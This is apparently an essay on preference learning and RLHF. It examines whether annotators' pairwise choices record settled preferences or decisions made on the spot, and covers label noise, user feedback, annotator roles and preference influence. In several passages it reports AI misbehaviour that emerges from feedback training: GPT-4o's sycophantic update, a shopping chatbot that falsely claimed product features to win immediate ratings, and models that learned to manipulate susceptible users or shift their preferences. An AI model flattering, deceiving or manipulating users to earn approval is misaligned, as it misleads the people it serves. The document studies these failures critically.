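If a developer asks 100 annotators once each and 65 choose reply A, the developer can't tell whether the annotators hold firm views that differ or all waver, each with a 65% chance of choosing A on any occasion. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) treats comparison data as capturing the share of people who choose each reply in a pair, whatever model the developer fits. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) calls this share the ground-truth preference and mentions annotators with fixed judgments as a common special case.

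Asking annotators the same question twice can distinguish firm preferences from wavering ones. Annotators with firm preferences always repeat their answers, while those who choose one option with 65% probability each time repeat theirs only 54.5% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²).

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly what each kind of data can establish. They add the possibility that some people have no preference but have to choose because the form requires it. For example, 30 annotators might always choose A while the other 70 click at random.

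| | Choose A when asked once | Give the same answer twice | Would click "no opinion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 always choose A, 35 always choose B | 65% | 100% | 0% |
| All 100 waver | 65% | 54.5% | 0% |
| 30 always choose A, 70 have no view | 65% | 65% | 70% |

In all three cases, two different annotators disagree 45.5% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues prove that subtracting from this the rate at which annotators disagree with themselves when asked again gives a measure of the lasting differences between them. That measure is 45.5 points for the firm annotators, zero for the wavering ones, and 10.5 points when 70 have no view. Saravanan and colleagues also prove that repeated questions alone can't show how many people have no view, so a developer needs a "no opinion" button as well as the repeats.

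The researchers suggest averaging the answers if people waver, training different models for different people if their differences last, and asking for more information if many have no view. No statistical test can reliably determine which remedy is right if the data contain only single forced choices.

Under the researchers' formula, a developer would need about 3,800 repeated judgments and 15,000 single ones on one pair to be 95% sure of picking the right response, assuming the true values are at least 0.2 away from the cutoffs. The formula is cautious, so fewer might be enough, but the developer would probably still have to pool many similar pairs to collect them.

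The proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent draws from the same probabilities. That assumption fails if she makes up her mind the first time she is asked. Suppose all 100 annotators are undecided until they are asked, and each then has a 65% chance of deciding for A. If they keep to their decisions, each gives the same answer the second time. The method would report strong and lasting differences between people, which would be real but would have formed only when the developer asked. Annotators who merely remember and repeat what they clicked would produce the same result.

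Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items to find non-attitudes and varying the wording to find constructed preferences. They regard consistency over time as one mark of a genuine preference. But a person who specified her end when first asked would also answer consistently on a retest, even if a different first question would have led her to specify it differently.

### Randomizing the first question

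An experiment could detect such decisions by varying the frame in which people first judge. The researcher would randomly assign half the annotators to judge the two replies after several items about medical accuracy, and the other half after several about kindness. A week later, everyone would judge the same replies again after a neutral set of items. The researcher would compare how often each group chose reply A each time.

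| | Difference between groups at first | Difference a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Settled preferences | None | None |
| Specifications prompted by the frame | Large | Still large |
| Elicitation artifacts | Large | Little or none |
| Non-attitudes | None | None |

Real annotators would be a mixture. For simplicity, suppose that people who respond to the frame always choose the reply it favors, so that only they create a difference between the groups. If 70% of the accuracy group and 20% of the kindness group choose A at first, the 50-point difference means that the frame determined the answer for half of the annotators. If the difference is 20 points a week later, then 20% of annotators kept to what they had decided in the first frame, and the effect wore off for the other 30%.

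The remaining half either had settled preferences or had no view. To separate them, the researcher would ask the neutral question once more. Suppose 75% of annotators repeat their previous answer. If those with no view and those for whom the frame wore off answer at random, half of them will repeat their answer by chance. A 75% repeat rate therefore means that 50% of all annotators have firm answers. Since 20% were already found to have made up their minds in the first frame, 30% had settled preferences and 20% had no view. These are estimates for the whole group, and they don't show which kind of judgment any one annotator made.

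The experiment would miss people who made up their minds on the spot but would have decided the same way in either frame. They would appear to have settled preferences, but the difference would matter little for training a reward model, since the frame didn't affect their decisions.

A more serious problem is that a lasting difference need not be a specification. It could also come from coherent arbitrariness, in which a person's later answers stay consistent with an arbitrary first one. To test this, the researcher could add two more groups whose first questions differ only in something irrelevant, such as which reply appears on the left. If position had as large a lasting effect as the items about accuracy and kindness, anchoring or memory would be the better explanation. If only those items had a lasting effect, people probably kept something they learned from considering the reasons.

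As with the grateful and angry users, the researcher could also use new messages the second time and tell people which items they had started with.

### Training on labels that someone flipped

Wu tested how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. He used the HH-RLHF data, with 160,800 pairs for training and 8,552 for testing, and randomly reversed between 10% and 50% of the training labels so that the rejected reply counted as the chosen one. He left the test labels unchanged. He then trained reward models of two sizes, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters.

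The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected replies fell steadily as he reversed more labels. It had halved when he reversed about 16% of labels for the small model and about 33% for the larger one. But the small model's accuracy, meaning how often it ranked the chosen reply higher, hardly changed at first:

| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
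| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

Arithmetic explains the pattern. Reversing a random share s of the labels multiplies every win rate's distance from 50% by 1 − 2s. Reversing 16% of the labels turns an 88% win rate into about 76%, which reduces the gap in scores from 2 to about 1.15. But accuracy only records which reply wins, and given enough data, random reversals can't change the winner until they reach half the labels.

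Accuracy can stay almost the same even when many rankings change, though. With 10% of the labels reversed, the small model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Some of these changes corrected mistakes, so accuracy fell by less than one point. With half the labels reversed, the labels held no information about which reply people preferred, yet the model still tended to score longer replies higher. If annotators click at random on many items, a reward model may similarly end up scoring a trait they weren't asked to judge.

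To see how this would affect a chatbot, Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to select the best. Wu then judged the selections with the reward model trained on the original labels. Selection improved the responses less as the share of reversed labels rose, and at 50% it was no better than picking at random. Yet the scores each reward model gave its own selections rose with the number of responses available, even at 50%, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought selection was working.

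The judge in this test had learned from annotators' choices, so the test measures how far selection departs from the original labels, but not whether those labels recorded anything people wanted. The dataset's researchers agreed with its annotators on only about 63% of pairs, and Wu estimates that 10 to 15% of the original labels were wrong. The share could be higher. If researchers and annotators made independent mistakes at the same rate, 63% agreement would imply that each was wrong about a quarter of the time. The halving points of 16% and 33% include only the errors that Wu added.

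Which labels Wu reversed mattered as much as how many. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps in score nearly destroyed what both models learned, and the small model ranked 40% of test pairs differently. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of the signal intact, and the small model ranked 23% of test pairs differently. Wu argues that close pairs contribute a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns. This explanation needs more testing, because the training formula alone would suggest the opposite, since a wrong label on a clear pair produces a much larger penalty than one on a close pair. If the result holds up, it is a problem for developers, because annotators are probably undecided most often on close pairs.

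Reversed labels are an imperfect stand-in for judgments formed on the spot because they contradict what the annotator chose. A constructed preference is still her choice, and if she specified an end, she may have had a good reason for it. Random reversals also change labels in both directions, while a frame shifts them in one. In the two-frame example, redesigning the form changed about 30 labels in every 100, all from A to B, and turned a gap of +0.63 into −0.63. Reversing 30% of the original labels at random would only have shrunk the gap to about +0.25.

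A frame would also be harder to notice. Wu could measure a fall in accuracy because he kept the original test labels. A developer normally takes test labels from the same form as the training labels, so the frame affects both. The reward model trained with the old form ranks A first, the one trained with the new form ranks B first, and each agrees with 65% of its own test labels for that pair. The developer would see the same accuracy both times, and would have to give the same pair to both models to find out that they disagree.

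## Feedback from users of deployed systems

A chatbot user judges replies to her own request, whereas an annotator has to guess what a stranger wants. If the user hasn't decided what she wants, the decision is hers to make, and the result will affect her. Developers learn from users through rating buttons, choices between two replies, edits to drafts, follow-up messages and records of which users return.

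### A letter to a brother

Suppose the user whose parent is ill asks the chatbot for a letter to her brother, whom she hasn't spoken to in six years. She says only that it should tell him the news in the right tone. The chatbot shows her two drafts side by side. The first gives the diagnosis, the hospital and the visiting hours. The second describes their childhood and includes an apology for the long silence. When she reads the second, she realizes that she doesn't want to apologize, because she still thinks he was in the wrong. She finds the first impersonal, like a notice from the hospital, but she picks it, adds "I'd like you to be there," and sends it.

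She started with an undecided end and made it specific by reading drafts. She decided that the letter should invite him without reopening the quarrel, which she couldn't have told the chatbot beforehand.

The user chose before she had finished deciding, and neither draft was what she wanted. From her choice, the developer learns that the plain draft beat the warm one. A reward model trained on that choice would learn to score impersonal letters higher, although she had found the impersonal letter too cold.

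Her edit contains more information. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes training the model to write the edited text, or treating the edited text as preferred to the model's draft. Either method could teach the model that such a letter needs an invitation. But if she also corrected the visiting hours, the same pair of texts would teach it the corrected hours too. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which examines clinicians' edits to AI drafts, warns against assuming that every edit is suitable as ground truth.

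A thumbs-up would be harder to interpret. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants treated the thumbs buttons as a quick way to mark a response helpful or unhelpful. The sister might click thumbs-up because the letter was good, or because the bad draft had helped her work out what to say.

Users rarely rate responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a chat tool for software developers, who rated only about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *Working with AI* (2025) cautions that some types of users give feedback more often than others, so thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may not show how well the AI does across tasks. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in just 1.25% of user messages, because satisfied users often end the conversation. People who give up also end the conversation, so silence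 doesn't show whether a user was satisfied.

If a woman uses an AI system to help write a letter to her brother and returns the next day, the developer can't tell from the visit whether the letter worked or her brother sent a hurtful reply.

### Requirements that arrive late

Users also write messages saying what is wrong with a reply. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that training models on the content of these messages helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

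Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the trouble lies in how researchers evaluate the improved replies. They had models revise replies from real conversations with and without the user's feedback. A large model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the feedback and 70% without it, and a small model 53% and 26%. For the cases where only the revision that used the feedback fixed the problem, they had a language model compare the two revisions. It preferred the fixed one in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. The exact figures are uncertain, because the automatic check for whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed only weakly with a human's judgments on these conversations. Still, a judge that sees only the original request has no information about what the user has decided since.

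Before the experiment, the researchers used a language model to filter out feedback that shouldn't apply to everyone asking the same question. In their example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. The model kept 47.9% of the feedback, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of its decisions in a sample.

This filter makes sense for a model that serves everyone, since most people asking for pasta don't need a vegan recipe. But the user may have been vegan all along, or may have decided on a vegan dinner after seeing how much cream the recipe used, and the filter discards the message either way. It would probably also discard the sister's refusal to apologize, and with it the general lesson that people writing such letters may need to see a draft before they can say what they want.

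### Training a model to help people decide

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, tried to teach models that lesson. In their example, a user wants an essay with a "unique" tone but can't say which. She finds one draft too emotional and the next too distant, and realizes only after several more turns that she wants something personal but restrained. *Conversations in Space* (2026) reviews earlier research that also found that people's goals took shape while they worked with a language model.

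Kim and colleagues represent what a user knows she wants at turn *t* as a set of requirements, I_t, which can grow but never shrink. The set excludes refinements she hasn't formed but would adopt if the assistant raised them. For example, someone who wants a poem about an animal might read one about a dog and realize that she wants a pet in it. The researchers trained models on conversations with simulated users. Each reply earned one point for every requirement it helped the user discover and lost up to one point for length. The best-trained models alternated between offering several options and developing one.

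In a test with 75 people, 84% of those who wrote with the trained model rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10. The figure was 80% for the original model and 72% for the original model with instructions to help users discover what they wanted. If the groups were equal in size, 84% and 80% reflect a difference of one person.

A more relevant result for specification is that only 4 of the 75 conversations contained a genuine reversal of preference. People mostly made their wishes more definite without abandoning them. However, someone who accepted whatever the drafts suggested wouldn't have reversed a preference either. The task also took only about 15 minutes, and participants didn't have to send the result to a family member.

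The researchers derived each simulated user's requirements from an existing story, article or drawing, so there was a right answer from the start. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may begin with no direction and form their wishes during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over what they want. One participant said the model "anticipated what I was thinking", but feeling this way doesn't show that the participant had the thought before the model expressed it.

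### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and three days later began withdrawing it because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI says these clicks are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favor agreeable replies. Its early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

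A made-up example shows how this could happen without any user changing her mind. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank reply 10 points and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs signal gives the frank reply 4 and the flattering one 9. The frank reply wins by 8.8 to 6.6 if thumbs count for a fifth of the total, but the flattering reply wins by 7.5 to 7 if they count for half.

The episode doesn't isolate the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information. OpenAI hasn't said how much each change contributed.

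Before the release, OpenAI had tested the model on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side choices and their usage. These users seemed to like it. The model's behavior seemed slightly off to some expert testers, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. The test was partly circular because it measured success with the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had used as a reward, so a model that had learned to earn thumbs-up ratings by flattery would tend to pass.

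A thumbs-up for flattery can be sincere. Suppose the sister writes a furious letter and gives the chatbot a thumbs-up for calling it brave. If she hasn't decided whether she wants an ally or a critic, her click may show only that the praise felt good. A reward model would learn to favor praise for the next furious letter too. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

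### Ratings before and after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much ratings change once people know the outcome. They gave 200 people an imaginary shopping task with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants questioned a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers used these returns to measure regret.

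Some participants used a chatbot trained on judgments made right after the conversation. Others used one trained on judgments made after a simulated outcome. (A language model made the judgments in both kinds of training, so people took part only in the test.)

| Chatbot trained on | Rating at once | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgments | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
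| Judgments in hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. The first had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Liang and colleagues explain that someone who rates advice immediately has to predict its results, and the chatbot can influence that prediction.

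Participants in this experiment had a fixed requirement for 8K resolution, so their later ratings corrected a false belief about the product. The sister's later rating could change for other reasons. If her brother replies kindly, she may start to want a full reconciliation and wish she had sent the warm draft. She would then be judging her choice by a standard she didn't have when she made it. Or the letter might get lost in the mail, and she would be disappointed for a reason unrelated to its tone. Ratings made in hindsight are good evidence of whether advice was accurate, but weaker evidence of what someone wanted when she asked for it.

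In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify conversations with Anthropic's Claude. In one group of roughly 50 cases, people had sent relatives, partners or former partners messages that Claude drafted or coached. Many regretted it, making remarks such as "it wasn't me". The drafts may never have expressed what these people wanted, or the people may have sincerely adopted the drafts' tone and then rejected it once they saw its effect.

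The researchers also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Conversations in which users risked forming false beliefs, or handed moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude, received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, partly because those signs included expressions of regret. Someone who later regretted a message but never told Claude would still count as satisfied.

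A model trained partly on human approval won't necessarily learn to take over people's decisions. Sharma and colleagues used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts. This did not substantially change the share of replies that took over the user's judgment.

### Choosing among the model's own drafts

The sister could choose only between drafts that the chatbot wrote. If a developer trains the next version on such choices, later users can choose only between drafts that version writes, and a small initial tendency in the drafts can grow.

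Suppose users have no settled preference between warm and restrained letters, 80% keep whichever draft they read first, and the model puts the warm draft first 60% of the time. Warm drafts then win 56% of comparisons (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), and a reward model scores them about 0.24 points higher. With strong training (β = 5), the next version puts the warm draft first about 83% of the time. Warm drafts now win 70% of comparisons, and after another round of training they come first more than 99% of the time. If the original model had put the restrained draft first 60% of the time, the same process would have led it to put restrained drafts first more than 99% of the time.

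The developer could stop this by shuffling the drafts, as long as the model still writes both kinds. Once it writes only warm drafts, users can choose only how warm the draft is.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a system can change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. Reinforcement learning usually scores every action with one fixed function. In the paper's model, the score also depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which the system's actions can alter. The developer then has to choose which θ to use for scoring.

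In their main example, a system can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist who is glad to see more conspiracy theories. A version with letters shows why the choice of θ matters. Suppose a user dislikes effusive letters and gives the first one −1, but reading it changes her taste, and she gives each later one +1. Restrained letters always get 0. A model that writes her ten effusive letters earns:

- +8 if she scores each letter by her taste at the time (−1 + 9)
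- −10 if her original taste scores all ten
- +10 if her final taste scores all ten

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained on clicks are closest to the first method. They liken standard RLHF to the third, because people judge replies after reading them. Both the first and third methods reward changing the user's taste. The second avoids that here, but it can hold people to preferences they have outgrown. It would keep giving someone letters that suited her before she had worked out what she wanted. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives and found that each either risked unwanted influence or was too cautious to be useful. In a related simulation, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that models trained on user feedback learned to manipulate susceptible users.

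Carroll and colleagues define influence as a difference from how the person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. For the sister, the comparison is with what she would have wanted if she had written the letter alone.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that this comparison should depend on the setting. For an AI tutor, it might be a human tutor, and for the letter, a friend who reads drafts. They also separate the AI's actions, such as the wording of the two drafts, from the design of the interaction, such as showing the drafts side by side. A developer can then vary one while holding the other constant to find out which is affecting people's choices.

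They propose several limits on how a system may change people, and two apply directly here. *Reflective endorsement* requires that the person, looking back with her later preferences, wouldn't much prefer a readily available alternative. *Bounded influence* limits how far and how fast her preferences may move from where they would be under the comparison.

Reflective endorsement alone wouldn't rule out the effusive letters, since the user ends up loving them. Bounded influence might, but it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, so the sister's discovery that she didn't want to apologize would count against the limit too. The formula also compares average preferences, so a system equally likely to push someone towards warmth or restraint could appear to have no influence on her. Kanwal and Tran present their mathematics as a starting point and leave open how to measure preferences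 and where to set the limits.

### What users would have wanted otherwise

A log of the sister's conversation can't show what she would have decided if she had seen other drafts or no drafts. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues' ratings don't show how the same users would have rated replies that left the decision to them.

Developers can get part of the answer by randomly assigning users to different versions of a system. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, reports that in an A/B test, a model trained on live user interactions increased the persistence of its edits by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13%. The comparison makes it reasonable to credit the new model with these changes. But programmers may keep code because it is good or because they haven't looked at it again. Cursor also warns that models can learn to exploit the way a company turns behavior into rewards.

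Randomizing which draft people see first and testing them again later would show whether drafts shape what people want, as it would for annotators. In a study of letters, the researcher could add a third group that writes without AI, to see what people do when no model has suggested a tone.

Continued use is also hard to interpret without a comparison group. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that were more or less inclined to act like a friend. Participants talked to it every weekday for four weeks. In the first conversation, they rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the more distant ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, and the friendlier versions were no more helpful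 overall. Yet people who used the friendlier versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and that difference grew over the month.

People can therefore become more attached to a chatbot while its appeal fades, and a developer who rewarded return visits could train a model to increase the attachment. Usage records from a deployed product might not show the fading appeal. In the trial, 89% of participants completed the study, so the ratings included those of people who had grown bored. Many of them would have quit a real product, and the average rating among the remaining users could have stayed high.

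## Whether judgments formed on the spot can serve as ground truth

An annotator may decide while labeling that helping a frightened person means steadying them. She may have reasoned well and may stand by her decision for years, but a developer who trains a chatbot to treat millions of people her way still needs a reason to count it as correct. If she had been reporting a preference she already held, the reason could be that she reported it accurately. Because she was making a decision instead, the developer needs a different reason, such as that she was entitled to make it.

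### What annotators are there to do

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three roles that annotators might have. In *extension*, they answer as the system's designers would if the designers had time to judge every reply. In *evidence*, they help the designers find something out, either a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or what a community believes. In *authority*, they have a right to settle how the system should behave because they represent the wider population, somewhat like a small legislature. The roles call for different annotators and different questions:

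| Role | Whom to recruit | A question that fits | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which reply best fits company policy? | One verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | One verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Keep the share of people giving each answer |
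| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as the usual default |

OpenAI openly gave its InstructGPT annotators the first role. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. In its 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". Coyne classes the workers' judgments as evidence, because Anthropic picked workers for the quality of their conversations and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. But letting workers interpret vague words as they see fit also invites them to decide what those words mean.

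Some of the roles are incompatible. A developer can't select annotators for agreeing with the designers, overrule them when they disagree, and then present their choices as the public's. A judgment can more easily serve as both evidence and authority. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get the facts right and because the court chose the jurors at random.

### When there is nothing to be right about

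A judgment formed on the spot can be evidence, but only of something that exists independently of it. A radiologist usually forms her view of a scan as she reads it, and that view is evidence because the tumor was either there or not before she looked. When there is such a fact, asking more people helps. If 11 annotators each independently have a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. With 101 annotators, it will be right about 98% of the time. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem, which Coyne cites in support of the evidence role.

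If an annotator instead specifies her end by choosing, her choice can't be evidence of which reply served that end better, because neither did before she decided. A hundred more annotators doing the same wouldn't supply that evidence, because they would also be making decisions.

Her choice is still good evidence of what she thinks now, and of what similar people might decide if asked in the same way. A developer could reasonably want to know that. But a finding that 60% of people would decide in favor of comfort doesn't by itself settle that chatbots should console, because someone with the right to make that a rule must still do so.

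Philosophers who think that people perceive ends will object that there is a fact about what helping a frightened person involves, and that the annotator saw it. If so, her choice is evidence of that fact. The developer should then recruit people who are good at seeing such facts, perhaps nurses, chaplains and people who have had this kind of news themselves, and should expect them mostly to agree. If they still disagreed after hearing each other's reasons, that would be evidence against there being a single fact they all perceived. Coyne holds that where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, only extension and authority remain.

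### Whose decision it was

Nobody has a better right than an annotator to decide what her own end involves. But her decision governs only what she does, such as how she consoles a friend or which chatbot she uses, and gives a stranger no reason to accept reply B. Coyne finds it implausible that a lone annotator has authority just because she is an annotator. A group might have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the designers have agreed to be bound by its decisions.

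A third condition, which seems just as important, is that the annotators know they are making a rule. Someone who says which reply she prefers hasn't said how a chatbot should treat everybody, and Treiman and colleagues found that people answered differently when they believed an AI would learn from their answers. A rule made by people who didn't know they were making one would not have much authority over anyone else.

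Whether the votes serve as evidence or as an exercise of authority also determines what the developer should train the chatbot to do when they split. Suppose a representative sample of a hundred people divides 60 to 40 in favor of reply B. If the votes are evidence of the community's views, the developer should conclude that the community is divided, and a chatbot that always consoled would misrepresent it. If they are an exercise of authority, they can settle the matter for B, and the 40 have some reason to go along, especially if they expect to win other votes, though Coyne notes that some philosophers doubt even this.

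The user has standing to decide that no sample of the public has, because her parent is the one who is ill. If she hasn't decided what she wants, an annotator has no preference to guess, and an annotator who settles the question makes a decision that belongs to her. A reply that respects this would say something kind and ask whether she wants to hear what to expect. Neither A nor B does that, so comparing them can't teach a reward model to prefer such a reply. The user's decision also covers only her own case, just as the woman who refused to apologize to her brother didn't decide for the next person with an estranged relative.

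When the end is the developer's, an annotator who meets a case that the guidelines don't cover is filling a gap in company policy. Her decision can bind if the developer has delegated such decisions to her or adopts this one later. OpenAI's researchers had a chance to adopt such decisions because they answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Usually, though, the developer receives only a click, which doesn't show that the annotator had to decide anything, so the developer doesn't know there is a decision to adopt.

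The developer's standing is also limited. Coyne thinks companies have a property interest, a reputation and perhaps a speech interest in how their models talk, which favors extension for style and helpfulness. Extension also keeps someone clearly responsible for harm. But he thinks it risks elitism and paternalism, and that decisions with a large public impact need a representative body. The message about the diagnosis falls between these cases. A hospital can decide how its doctors introduce themselves, but a patient who asks for her prognosis has a claim to hear it. The warmth of reply B looks like a matter of how doctors introduce themselves, while leaving out the survival figures looks more like withholding a prognosis.

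A company may be tempted to say that the public chose its chatbot's behavior, even though its own staff wrote the instructions, screened the annotators and discarded the answers they disliked. Coyne compares this to what other philosophers call *agency laundering*, because the company seems to have handed over responsibility that it still has.

Coyne mainly recommends splitting the labeling job into separate questions and giving each the role that suits it. People with medical training could check the facts in reply A. A representative sample could say whether "nothing needs deciding today" sounds condescending, and the designers could choose the tone. But someone would still have to decide how to weigh information against comfort, as the annotator had to in the original comparison. Splitting the questions makes this decision harder to overlook, but Coyne acknowledges that it remains and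 says that the choice among extension, evidence and authority arises again for the weighting.

### Counting unsettled answers for less

A statistician might think these requirements are too strict for a click. On the random-utility view, a person's liking for each reply varies from moment to moment, and the share of times she picks A measures how strongly she leans towards it, regardless of when she formed that leaning. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for some constructed preferences, but not for non-attitudes or for answers that change with wording or order.

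The share also depends on the choice of contexts. An annotator who picks A in 75% of the layouts a developer happened to try may pick it more or less often in the situations where users send such messages.

The view also doesn't fit a person who makes up her mind. If she picks A 75% of the time before deciding and every time afterward, and half of her answers come from each period, her average is 87.5%, which isn't true of her in either period. And if the decision wasn't hers to make, giving her answer less weight doesn't help, because a stranger would still be partly deciding for the user.

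### Whether to align with preferences at all

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that preferences are the right target. They call the usual approach *preferentist* and break it into four claims: that people act, roughly, to satisfy their preferences, that being rational means maximizing expected utility, that aligning AI with one person means satisfying that person's preferences, and that aligning it with many people means satisfying their combined preferences. They argue instead that people construct preferences out of reasons and values, so a system that learns only the preferences misses the reasons and values behind them.

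Part of their case concerns what choices can reveal. A common model in AI research makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's expected utility to the person and β is how reliably she picks the better one. For two replies, this gives

P(A chosen over B) = σ(β(U(A) − U(B)))

which is the reward model's formula with β added. Now reverse the sign of β and of both utilities. The two minus signs cancel, so every prediction stays the same. The clicks therefore fit an annotator who is trying to pick the better reply and one who is trying to pick the worse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a rule favoring simpler explanations can't exclude such possibilities. Nobody seriously believes that annotators aim for the worse reply, but the grounds for dismissing it come from knowing people, not from the data.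 The belief that annotators are reporting preferences rather than making decisions also needs support from outside the data.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would limit reward learning to narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on a single scale. Elsewhere, they want AI systems to follow standards that suit their social role, such as that of a good assistant, and the people affected to negotiate those standards. A developer would then ask what a good assistant owes someone who has just received grave news, rather than which reply an annotator likes.

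One reply is that "good assistant" is about as vague as "helpful". People would still have to work out what it requires, probably by considering cases like this one. But the proposal still has an advantage, because the people considering the cases would know they were agreeing on a standard, and the people it affects would take part.

Preferentists can also repair their view by using either *laundered* preferences, which are corrected for a person's biases, or her preferences about her own preferences. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) answer in *Full-Stack Alignment* that these repairs rely on standards from outside the preferences themselves. To correct a preference formed without full information, someone must first say what would count as full information. If fifty items about tone led an annotator to choose B, her ranking of the replies doesn't settle whether the items biased her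 or reminded her of something she ought to consider, and a longer list of her rankings wouldn't settle it either.

A recent survey suggests that the criticism has had little effect on most of the field. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 much-cited papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with values. They found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values and 79% never defined values. They also report that 53% treated values as fixed, but that figure deserves little trust because they agreed with each other on that question only 51% of the time, compared with 85.5% on the question about preferences.

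### Recording more than a ranking

Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, which are structured descriptions of what people care about, why, and in which situations. They reject both preferences and plain written principles. In their example, a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. The instruction to "be helpful" could support handing over the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas.

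They compare their proposal to a grammar, which limits the form of a sentence without dictating what anyone says. Under one possible rule, a consideration counts as a value only if it is part of living well and not merely a means to something else. Under another, a new value counts as an improvement only if it corrects an error or omission in the old one, or shows how to balance two conflicting values.

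For the diagnosis, such a record would contain much more than "B beat A". It might state that the annotator looked for signs of what the person could take in, that she regards this as part of respecting someone, and that she thinks it applies in the first hours after the diagnosis but not to a nurse who wants the figures. Richardson's definition requires clauses of this kind. A developer could check them against later cases, and a user could dispute them.

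Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Its rules about what counts as a value come from particular philosophers, so it borrows outside standards as preferentists do, though it at least states them openly. A detailed record can also be false, as when some of Wu's participants gave specific reasons for choosing replies they had actually rejected.

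A more modest demand is that developers publish what they asked. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF is partly a survey, because it collects and combines people's judgments, and partly content moderation, because it determines what a model may say. They find that it falls short of established survey standards on matters such as whether the questions measure what they are supposed to and which population the answers represent. They examined OpenAI's public reports and documentation from 2017 onward and conclude that companies disclose too little for outsiders to evaluate whose views a model reflects.

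The exact wording of the instructions and the question would be a technical detail if annotators were reporting settled preferences. But if they were deciding, the wording helped determine what they decided, and a reader who doesn't know it can't tell how much of the result came from the annotators. Publishing the instructions and the question would let other people judge whether the annotators had the standing to decide, though it wouldn't give them standing they lacked.

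### The defense that it works

Developers can answer these criticisms by pointing out that people find models trained with RLHF far more useful than models that merely continue text, and that they achieved this without settling what preferences are. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that many comparisons involve clear differences in quality, where stable preferences are likely.

The defense is good for much of the data. Some decisions have to be made, but it matters little which option is chosen. If half the annotators would have chosen bullet points and half paragraphs, a chatbot that uses either one will serve people well enough.

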